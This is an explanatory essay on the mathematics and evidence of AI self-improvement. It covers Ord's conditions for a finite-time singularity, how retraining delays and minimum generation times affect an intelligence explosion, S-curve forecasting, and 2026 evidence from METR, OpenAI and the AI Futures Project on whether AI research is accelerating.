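Suppose that each round doubles capability, and that the first round takes 12 months and every later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, which adds up to 24 months, as in Solomonoff's series. If no round can take less than a month, the first four rounds stay the same and every later round takes a month.

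| Round | Capability after it | Length, no floor | Finished in month | Length, one-month floor | Finished in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 months | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 months | 18 | 6 months | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 months | 21 | 3 months | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.5 months | 22.5 | 1.5 months | 22.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.75 months | 23.25 | 1 month | 23.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | 23.98 | 1 month | 28.5 |
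| 20 | about a million | 1 minute | just under 24 | 1 month | 38.5 |

Without the floor, capability reaches infinity at 24 months, but with it, growth eventually becomes exponential, doubling every month, or increasing about 4,000-fold a year.

Ord's theorem gives the general rule. Write Tₙ for the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ for the amount that round adds to capability, A. Then A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

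T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound

Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A can reach infinity only through infinitely many rounds. These can all finish by a given date only if their lengths add up to a finite total. The gains must also not shrink so quickly that A never passes some level. If both conditions hold, A passes every level before the total time is up. If the lengths have no finite total, A cannot reach infinity by any date, however large the gains.

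If rounds have a minimum length above zero, the Tₙ cannot have a finite total. The total is also infinite if rounds shrink towards zero too slowly. For example, if the nth round lasts 12/n months, the rounds take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months and so on, and their total grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. Even so, if each round doubles capability, it doubles 82 times in the first five years and more than 12,000 times in the first ten.

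Ord contrasts a loop like this with one whose rounds shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and whose nth round adds 1/n to capability. If the first round takes a month, capability rises by less than 70 in the first 50 months, then reaches infinity about 50 months later. So whether a loop ever reaches infinity is a poor guide to how fast it grows over the period that matters.

### Acceleration without infinity

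In the standard equation, dA/dt = kAᵖ, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. If every round of improvement takes the same time, A stays finite at every date, however much each round adds. Suppose that A starts at 2 and is squared every month. After ten months it is about 10³⁰⁸, a number with no physical meaning but still a finite one, and its doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. A shrinking doubling time therefore shows that growth is accelerating, but A can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the length of each round, also shrinks.

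For a milder case, Ord takes a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, A would follow

A = e^(0.05t²)

where t is in months. That is about a 1,300-fold increase after one year and a 3-trillion-fold increase after two, with no infinity at any date. A hyperbola behaves differently. One divided by its growth rate falls in a straight line, so if growth went from 10% to 20% in a month, the hyperbola would reach infinity a month later, just when Ord's example reaches 30%. Real data are rarely clean enough to use this as a test.

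Ord thinks that once rounds take time, growth is by default super-exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. This qualifies results from continuous models, such as a simulation by Davidson and colleagues in which fully automating software research and 5% of the research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. A minimum time per round would remove the singularity, but capability might still rise enormously in those six years.

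Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a version of Ord's result for the law of motion itself. They assume that better AI starts doing research only after a deployment delay, D, while ideas get harder to find as soon as the frontier advances:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × [k × A(t−D)]^λ

Here c and k are constants, and r is λ/β because AI labour is the only research input. With no delay and illustrative values that give an r of 1.386, A reaches infinity in just under 17 months. With any fixed delay D, A stays finite at all times, whatever the value of r. This is because the research labour available in each period of length D depends on A in the period before, which is already finite, so A can rise only by a finite amount.

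Growth is still very fast. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r every D, so with a three-month delay the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. If A had grown tenfold by some date and followed the long-run pattern from then on, its total growth would reach 100-fold about six months later, 10,000-fold after about a year and 10¹⁶-fold after a little over two years.

Real rounds also vary in length. In a separate model by Li and colleagues, which has no deployment delay, improvements arrive at random, but more often as capability rises. In 90% of cases, capability reaches infinity after 15.5 to 17.9 months if each improvement adds 1%, and after 9.7 to 31.9 months if each one doubles capability. When progress comes in a few large steps, even someone who knew every parameter could not predict closely when the explosion would happen.

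### Ord's four phases

Combining a floor on the generation time with a ceiling on capability gives Ord's picture of how an explosion might unfold:

1. **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and capability doubles at a steady rate.
2. **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. **Machine-speed exponential.** The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is much faster than in the human phase, but its rate has stopped rising.
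4. **Levelling off.** Capability nears its ceiling, and the curve turns out to be logistic.

A model of accelerating growth may fit the second phase very well but fail in the third. Even in the second phase, the growth rate rises more and more slowly towards the end, so a single super-exponential formula is unlikely to fit the whole phase.

The picture assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round instead *added* the same amount, growth would become linear once the generation time hit its floor. The third phase also requires many doublings between reaching that floor and reaching the ceiling. In the table above, the generation time reaches its floor after four doublings. If the ceiling were 40 doublings away and nothing slowed progress before then, the machine-speed phase would last three years. That phase never appears in Davidson and Houlden's simulation,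 where the growth rate peaks and then declines.

The phase an observer sees can also depend on the measure, as with Elo ratings in chess. In the example with growth of 10%, 20% and 30%, A is super-exponential, but its logarithm is 0.05t², which grows more slowly than any exponential. Two people could plot the same progress, one using A and the other its logarithm, and disagree about whether an explosion was under way.

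Taking logarithms cannot create or remove an infinity, but some measures become infinite when something ordinary happens. For example, an AI's average number of tasks per failure is 10 at a 90% success rate, 100 at 99%, and infinite at 100%. Ord borrows a distinction from physics, where some infinities, such as the one at a black hole's event horizon, come from the choice of coordinates and disappear when physicists choose better ones.

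METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the sort of computer tasks in METR's benchmark, but it might still be unable to learn continually, or need far more examples than a person does. Effective compute has a related problem. Even with unlimited computation, current methods might produce AI that does poorly on tasks where answers are hard to score cleanly.

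### Retraining from scratch

The most obvious reason each round would have a minimum length is that new models need training. Training a leading model took about three months in 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In a worked example from Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software doubles seven times in 2.4 months, which is less time than one such training run takes. Better prompts or more efficient ways of running a model could take effect immediately, but a better training algorithm helps only once somebody has trained a model with it.

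Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay a software explosion but not to prevent one, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. In their example, runs initially take two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient. The company could make the next run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute.

If every generation repeated this, the runs would take 60, 20, 6.7, 2.2 days and so on, for a total of 90 days, which satisfies Ord's condition on generation times. After seven such gains, a run would take 40 minutes and training would be about 20 billion times as efficient as at the start. But the gains could not continue for much longer, because these seven would use up ten of the roughly 12 orders of magnitude in Forethought's rough estimate of how far software can improve. Training runs would get very short only as software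 approached that ceiling.

Companies also choose how long their training runs last, weighing the price of computation against the value of finishing sooner. Eth and Davidson point out that fast progress would favour short runs, since a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. But they accept that ever-shorter runs might be incompatible with keeping returns above 1.

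Forethought estimated the delay in two ways, starting with a simple argument. Suppose research speed doubles with every five doublings of software. If models also need retraining, halving the length of a whole round means halving the training time too. That takes one more doubling of efficiency, which the company uses to train an equally capable model in half the time. Research speed then doubles with every six doublings of software.

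Retraining adds little to the length of an explosion unless the explosion would have been very sudden. If research speed would have doubled with every five doublings of software, each software doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and the whole series would take 7.7 times as long as the first doubling. If retraining raises the five doublings to six, those figures become 89% and 9.2 times, so the series takes about a fifth longer. If research speed would have doubled with every doubling of software, retraining makes that every second doubling, and the series takes about 70% longer.

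Forethought's other estimate comes from a spreadsheet model that starts when AI has just automated all AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass in the model before software reaches infinity, for different lengths of the first training run.

| Software doublings needed to double the speed of research | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
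|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion last 2 to 3.5 times as long in the spreadsheet, compared with 1.2 times as long in the simple argument. The simple argument assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. In the spreadsheet, research has already sped up tenfold, but the first run is still full length. Retraining therefore matters most if full automation arrives suddenly.

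Part of the slowdown comes from dividing the chips, not from waiting for training to finish. In the version with retraining, half the chips go to training and half to research, while in the version without it, all of them go to research. Halving the research chips would by itself double the time to infinity, which is about the size of the whole slowdown when the first training run takes 30 days.

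The spreadsheet also has no rounds in Ord's sense. It adds each day's training to the model already in use, and each day's training is more efficient than the last, so no minimum generation time stops software from reaching infinity. A developer who had to start again with every model would progress more slowly. Forethought warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies cannot split training across enough chips. Each training step builds on the one before, so there may be a limit to how much a company can shorten training.

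### Delay and the threshold for self-amplification

A fixed delay rules out infinity, but it does not decide whether one improvement leads to a bigger one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates these two questions. His measure of capability, x, is logarithmic: it rises by equal amounts each time the cost of a fixed set of research tasks falls by the same proportion. He writes

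R = χa/σ

where a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder.

Burtsev calls R a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Suppose that a laboratory makes one small improvement that it would otherwise have missed. The lead this gives it grows over later rounds if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. This threshold does not depend on the length of the delay or the amount of research. A laboratory can therefore progress rapidly with R below 1 by spending heavily, or pass the threshold without anyone noticing a change of pace.

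The delay affects how fast the lead grows. However much research a laboratory does, the lead can grow at a rate of no more than

ln(R)/τ

where τ is the time an improvement takes to come back as better research. With R at 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the lead doubles every ten months at best. Halving the delay halves that to five months.

Li and colleagues found the same rate. Their equation is the special case of Burtsev's in which progress gets harder at a constant rate and the strength of the feedback is constant, so R equals λ/β. The logarithm of capability then grows at a long-run rate of ln(r)/D, however productive the researchers are. This agreement is a reason to trust the algebra, but it does not show that either equation describes real AI research.

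Burtsev also ran scenarios with a half-year delay and different strengths of feedback. He placed artificial general intelligence and superintelligence at arbitrary points on his scale and set the baseline so that they were 72 years apart without feedback. Weak feedback shortened the gap to 53 years, and three stronger settings shortened it to 12, 2.7 and 0.45 years. He chose the settings to show different kinds of behaviour, so these figures are not forecasts.

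In the fastest scenario, AI crosses from one level to the other in less than one delay, because research during those months benefits from the already large improvements of the previous half-year. A minimum generation time limits how often improvements compound, but not how quickly AI can cross a given range of capability.

The length of a round can also matter less than the strength of the feedback. Burtsev compared a group of secretive laboratories, whose improvements fed back into their research after 0.3 years, with an open group that shared its results and had a delay of 0.5 years. Each laboratory in the open group put in less research effort, and none had an R above 1 by itself. Yet the open group went from general intelligence to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the secretive group, because an improvement in one laboratory raised productivity in the others.

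### How firm is the floor?

Every round of AI development takes some time, but it is hard to decide which round to measure. In Ord's examples, designing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips takes decades, designing a better method of pretraining (the long first stage of training, when a model learns mostly from text) takes months, and rewriting a scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and manages its tools) takes seconds. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* groups algorithms, data and enhancements made after training into one software loop, but those improvements can take very different amounts of time to apply.

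A minimum of a few seconds per round would make no practical difference to an explosion. But Ord argues that the fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if the rest stayed unchanged. An AI that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may make some gains, but he thinks it is very unlikely to take off without changes to the model itself.

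This is a plausible judgement, but the mathematics neither proves nor disproves it. Li and colleagues' proof covers systems in which all AI labour passes through the delay, and they say it does not cover systems that also have an instant feedback channel. If improvements that need no retraining had returns above 1 by themselves, they could keep accelerating while the pretrained model stayed the same. The estimates of r for image recognition, chess and other software do not help much here, because they do not separate improvements by how long they take to apply.

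Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about the fast loops. They suggest that progress might continue through scaffolding, prompting, short fine-tuning runs or direct changes to existing models, and that companies short of training time would have a strong incentive to look for such methods. They accept that all of these methods might stop producing gains.

How short a round can get matters much more than whether there is a minimum. If each round doubles capability, a trillionfold increase takes 40 rounds. If every round takes the minimum time, that is ten years with a minimum of three months, a little over three years with one month, and less than six weeks with one day. Ord gives no figure for the minimum. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on tasks with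 checkable answers.

Even a minimum length for each round that prevented any acceleration would not make progress manageable. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and never sped it up again, every year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

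## Whether current data show speeding up or levelling off

A common objection to forecasts of runaway AI progress is that exponential growth always levels off, forming an S-curve. Bacteria run out of food and epidemics run out of people to infect, so critics expect AI progress to level off too, probably soon.

Takeoff modellers accept that growth has to end, but not that it will end soon. The existence of a limit is equally true at every date, so it isn't evidence that growth will end at any particular one. The same argument could have been made about chips in 1971, and transistor density kept doubling for another four decades.

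### Dating a plateau

One way to find the date when growth levels off would be to look for the curve starting to bend. In the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is k(1 − A/K), so it falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling K that the quantity A has reached. The table measures time in doublings at the original pace.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with the start | Doubling times left before the halfway point |
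|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 10.0 |
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 95% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The growth rate doesn't fall by 5% until A reaches 5% of its ceiling, a little over four doubling times before the halfway point. If A doubles every seven months, as METR's time horizon does, a forecaster who could measure its growth rate to within 5% would get two and a half years' warning of the halfway point. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. A forecaster who could only detect a 25% fall would get about 11 months' warning.

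Early data are even less useful for estimating where the ceiling is. If it is 100 times today's level, growth is now at 99% of its unhindered rate, and if it is 10,000 times, at 99.99%. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster would have to know the growth rate to within 1%. But with a seven-month doubling time, growth would reach half the ceiling in 3.9 years in the first case and 7.8 years in the second.

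Nobody knows whether the curve is logistic, which *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes as a worse problem than noisy data. If a curve is known to be logistic, three exact measurements determine its three free parameters, and many noisy ones would eventually do the same. But many S-shaped curves start out as near-perfect exponentials and differ only in how the slowdown sets in.

Suppose A's growth rate is k(1 − (A/K)ⁿ), where K is A's ceiling. With n = 1, this is the logistic curve. With n = ½, the growth rate has fallen by 5% when A is at only 0.25% of its ceiling, 11 doubling times (at the original growth rate) before A reaches half the ceiling. With n = 2, the rate has fallen by 5% when A is at 22% of its ceiling, 1.3 doubling times before it reaches half. With n = 10, the rate has fallen by only 0.1% when A reaches half its ceiling, so data up to that point would show almost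 no sign of levelling off.

The essay gives the example of a new technology whose early sales come from enthusiasts. If everyone else behaves differently, the early sales figures contain no information about when sales will peak. Data on AI could have the same problem if progress eventually stops for a reason that has not yet begun to slow it, such as a shortage of some kind of training data. AI's help with research could also hide a slowdown that had already started.

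Researchers can sometimes estimate a ceiling before growth slows. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and epidemiologists can often set a tighter limit by estimating how many people each case infects. Davidson and Houlden attempt a similar estimate for software, and their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude doesn't rely on any slowdown in recent data. Even a rough ceiling is useful, because under exponential growth, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the halfway point by only 3.3 doublings.

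### Has the pace already changed?

To test whether AI progress has recently sped up or slowed down, Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch built from maths benchmarks.

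The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique can speed up progress without any feedback loop, and the effect may fade once developers have made the easy gains. In May 2026, Todd looked for signs of a loop in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought it was too early to tell. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had done unusually well, but it was only one model, and an unusually large increase in training computation might have explained its results.

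### METR inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence since then comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 people there. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and headcount, and records of how much Anthropic's staff used AI.

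METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Points on such an index behave like a logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the points gained per year squares the factor by which effective compute grows each year. If a point takes 15% more effective compute, as on Epoch's index, then gaining 15 points a year means about an eightfold increase in effective compute, and gaining 1.9 times as many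 points means more than a fiftyfold increase.

The estimate depends on several choices. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

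The apparent trend also depends on whether the data include unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding its newest internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR also lists reasons why it might be overstating the acceleration. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. METR might also be understating it, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has at times risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

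### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that training computation had not started growing faster, but thought that causes other than AI had contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People answered them quickly on Slack, and one person's gain does not produce an equal gain for the company.

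Amounts of code are easier to count. In July, METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold rise in code output per Anthropic contributor implies about researchers' overall productivity. Let g be how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, c the share of working time that coding took before AI, and σ the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. Then

U = [c × g^(σ−1) + (1 − c)]^(1/(σ−1))

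M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where U is the researcher's overall productivity gain and M is the increase in code, here 8. If coding used to take a third of the time, U is 1.9 when σ is 0.5 and 2.0 when σ is 1 or 2. If it took half, U is between 2.7 and 2.9. The result hardly depends on σ, which is lucky, because nobody knows it.

In most models, a twofold or threefold gain in productivity is too small to double the pace of progress, because limited computation and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas hold it back. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double when labour works about five times as fast, and puts the figure at about eight times for the AI Futures Model. So either productivity had grown a lot between July and October, or progress responds to labour more strongly than modellers thought, or something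 besides labour was speeding up progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that the speedup came from more computation for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but experiments use a separate share of a company's chips. A rise in that share could speed up research whether or not AI was doing more of the work. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but became less comfortable with doing so over the following weeks.

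Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit the evidence together. The redactions also cover METR's work on bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computation or data would block progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident.

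According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it means that a company preparing to sell shares controls the best evidence of acceleration. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's access depends on the company's cooperation, and quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much".

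Evidence from public models is easier to check but may not stay informative for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence, from tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents. An AI classifier sorted the tasks by how long a person would need to do them and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

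Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

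By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI warns against reading too much into this, partly because its supply of computation had also grown. As agents take over the easy tasks, the ones they can't do will also take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. People still choose what to work on, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what agents write.

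These are real tasks, unlike benchmark tasks, but researchers choose which ones to give to agents. If they assign harder work as the agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability does. If they hold back work that agents do badly, success rates will overstate the agents' ability.

### The forecast that moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project had been updating its model every few months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. They had grown unhappy with using METR's time horizon to predict when AI could replace a company's coders, because nobody knew how long a task would be long enough. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate that speedup to the level at which AI could replace the coders.

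METR's report contradicted the forecasts less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from METR's estimate and its guess of 80% that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The calculation is roughly 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1), where 1.9 comes from the benchmark index. Even Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

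The group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

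They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up gained with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
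| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share much of their data. Most use data from Anthropic or its employees' opinions of their own productivity, which METR considers weak. The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Model, whose developers ran it as before and discarded every simulated history in which AI's contribution in November 2026 did not match METR's figure. Under 4% of the runs with Kokotajlo's settings reach 1.7, so the forecast depends on unusual combinations of parameters. If the model's structure is wrong, this filtering will select wrong parameters that compensate for the error.

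In the median run that survived the filtering, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This looks doubtful, because OpenAI describes people setting the priorities, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people.

The developers looked for the mistake in both the parameter values and the structure of the model, but reached no strong conclusion. Their main suspect is how the model handles coding by AI that falls just short of replacing all human coders. This is a natural suspect because the December 2025 version assumed that extra coding labour adds little to research output, which makes it hard for coding assistants to speed up progress by 70%. If that assumption is wrong, the speed-up may be weak evidence about research taste, and the February date loses much of its support.

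Tadepalli separately objects to the forecast of AI that outperforms experts at everything. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which many people with longer timelines accept may happen soon. They expect the delay to come afterwards, when AI needs data from other kinds of work, and METR's report contains no evidence on that step. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration shift the dates a lot.

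### Naam's calculation

The futurist Ramez Naam reached a very different conclusion in September 2026, before METR published its report. He expects AI to keep improving extremely quickly compared with almost any other technology, but calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

If the research loop has a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, an extra unit of progress produces another 0.2 through better research, then 0.04, then 0.008, and so on, for a total of 1.25. At a tenth of the strength, the total is 1.11. In Burtsev's notation, R is between 0.1 and 0.2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a figure of about 0.6 for the research loop, so analysts who agree that the loop is too weak still differ by a factor of three or more on how weak.

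Naam also compares benchmarks with OpenAI's research data. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents could complete tasks of roughly 15 minutes with 80% reliability. METR had estimated three hours for Mythos Preview on METR's coding tasks, and the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted about 11 hours by July, 44 times OpenAI's figure. Naam's November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He attributes the gap to the benchmarks, because tests that a computer can mark tend to leave out the messy parts of a job.

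Naam admits that the tasks differ and the comparison is not exact. The result also depends heavily on the 80% threshold. OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on 86% of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, so they could not do much better than 80% on longer ones. A lower threshold would give a longer task length, and an unreliable agent can still save researchers a lot of time if they can quickly tell when it has failed. For a loop with no people in it, Naam's stricter standard is better, because errors build up over a long chain of tasks.

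### Does a faster pace mean that r is above 1?

A speed-up of 1.7 does not by itself show that r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Suppose that software normally supplies half of AI progress and that computation keeps growing as before. For overall progress to run 1.7 times as fast, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast. With λα at 0.35, the value used earlier for how strongly extra labour speeds up research, that takes about 12 times as much research labour. This calculation does not involve β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so the same increase in labour would produce the same speed-up whether r was high or low.

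β determines what happens next. If it is 0.25, r is 1.4, and if it is 0.5, r is 0.7. Let AI take over all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let software double ten times. In the first case progress is then twice as fast as at the start, and in the second it has slowed to about a third of its starting pace. An observer in 2026 would see the same 1.7 in both.

A better test is how much the speed-up grows as AI improves. In one of their filtered runs, Lifland and colleagues assume an AI speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. By the same reasoning as before, software progress went from 1.4 to 2.4 times its normal pace, an increase of 0.78 of a doubling. Effective compute historically grew about 13.5-fold a year, or 3.75 doublings. At one and a half times that rate, it doubles about 2.8 times in six months, so each doubling of effective compute raised the speed of software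 progress by 0.28 of a doubling.

If the stock of chips is fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if that number exceeds β. The AI Futures Model's median for β is 0.32, so the loop falls just short. But nobody knows the May speed-up to within 0.1, and if it was 1.1 instead of 1.2, the same calculation gives 0.36, which is just enough.

The sum probably makes the loop look stronger than it is, because not all of the gain came from better models. Companies also bought more chips to run agents on, and staff got used to working with them. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by usage, used coding agents modestly. By mid-August that researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices. Once staff have caught up in this way, it stops adding to the speed-up.

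The clearest evidence would come from a company that kept its chips constant while its AI improved, but no leading company has done that. Even a forced restriction is a poor substitute for that test. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August 2026, the chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% within a week, but its researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, making up about 85% of the drop.
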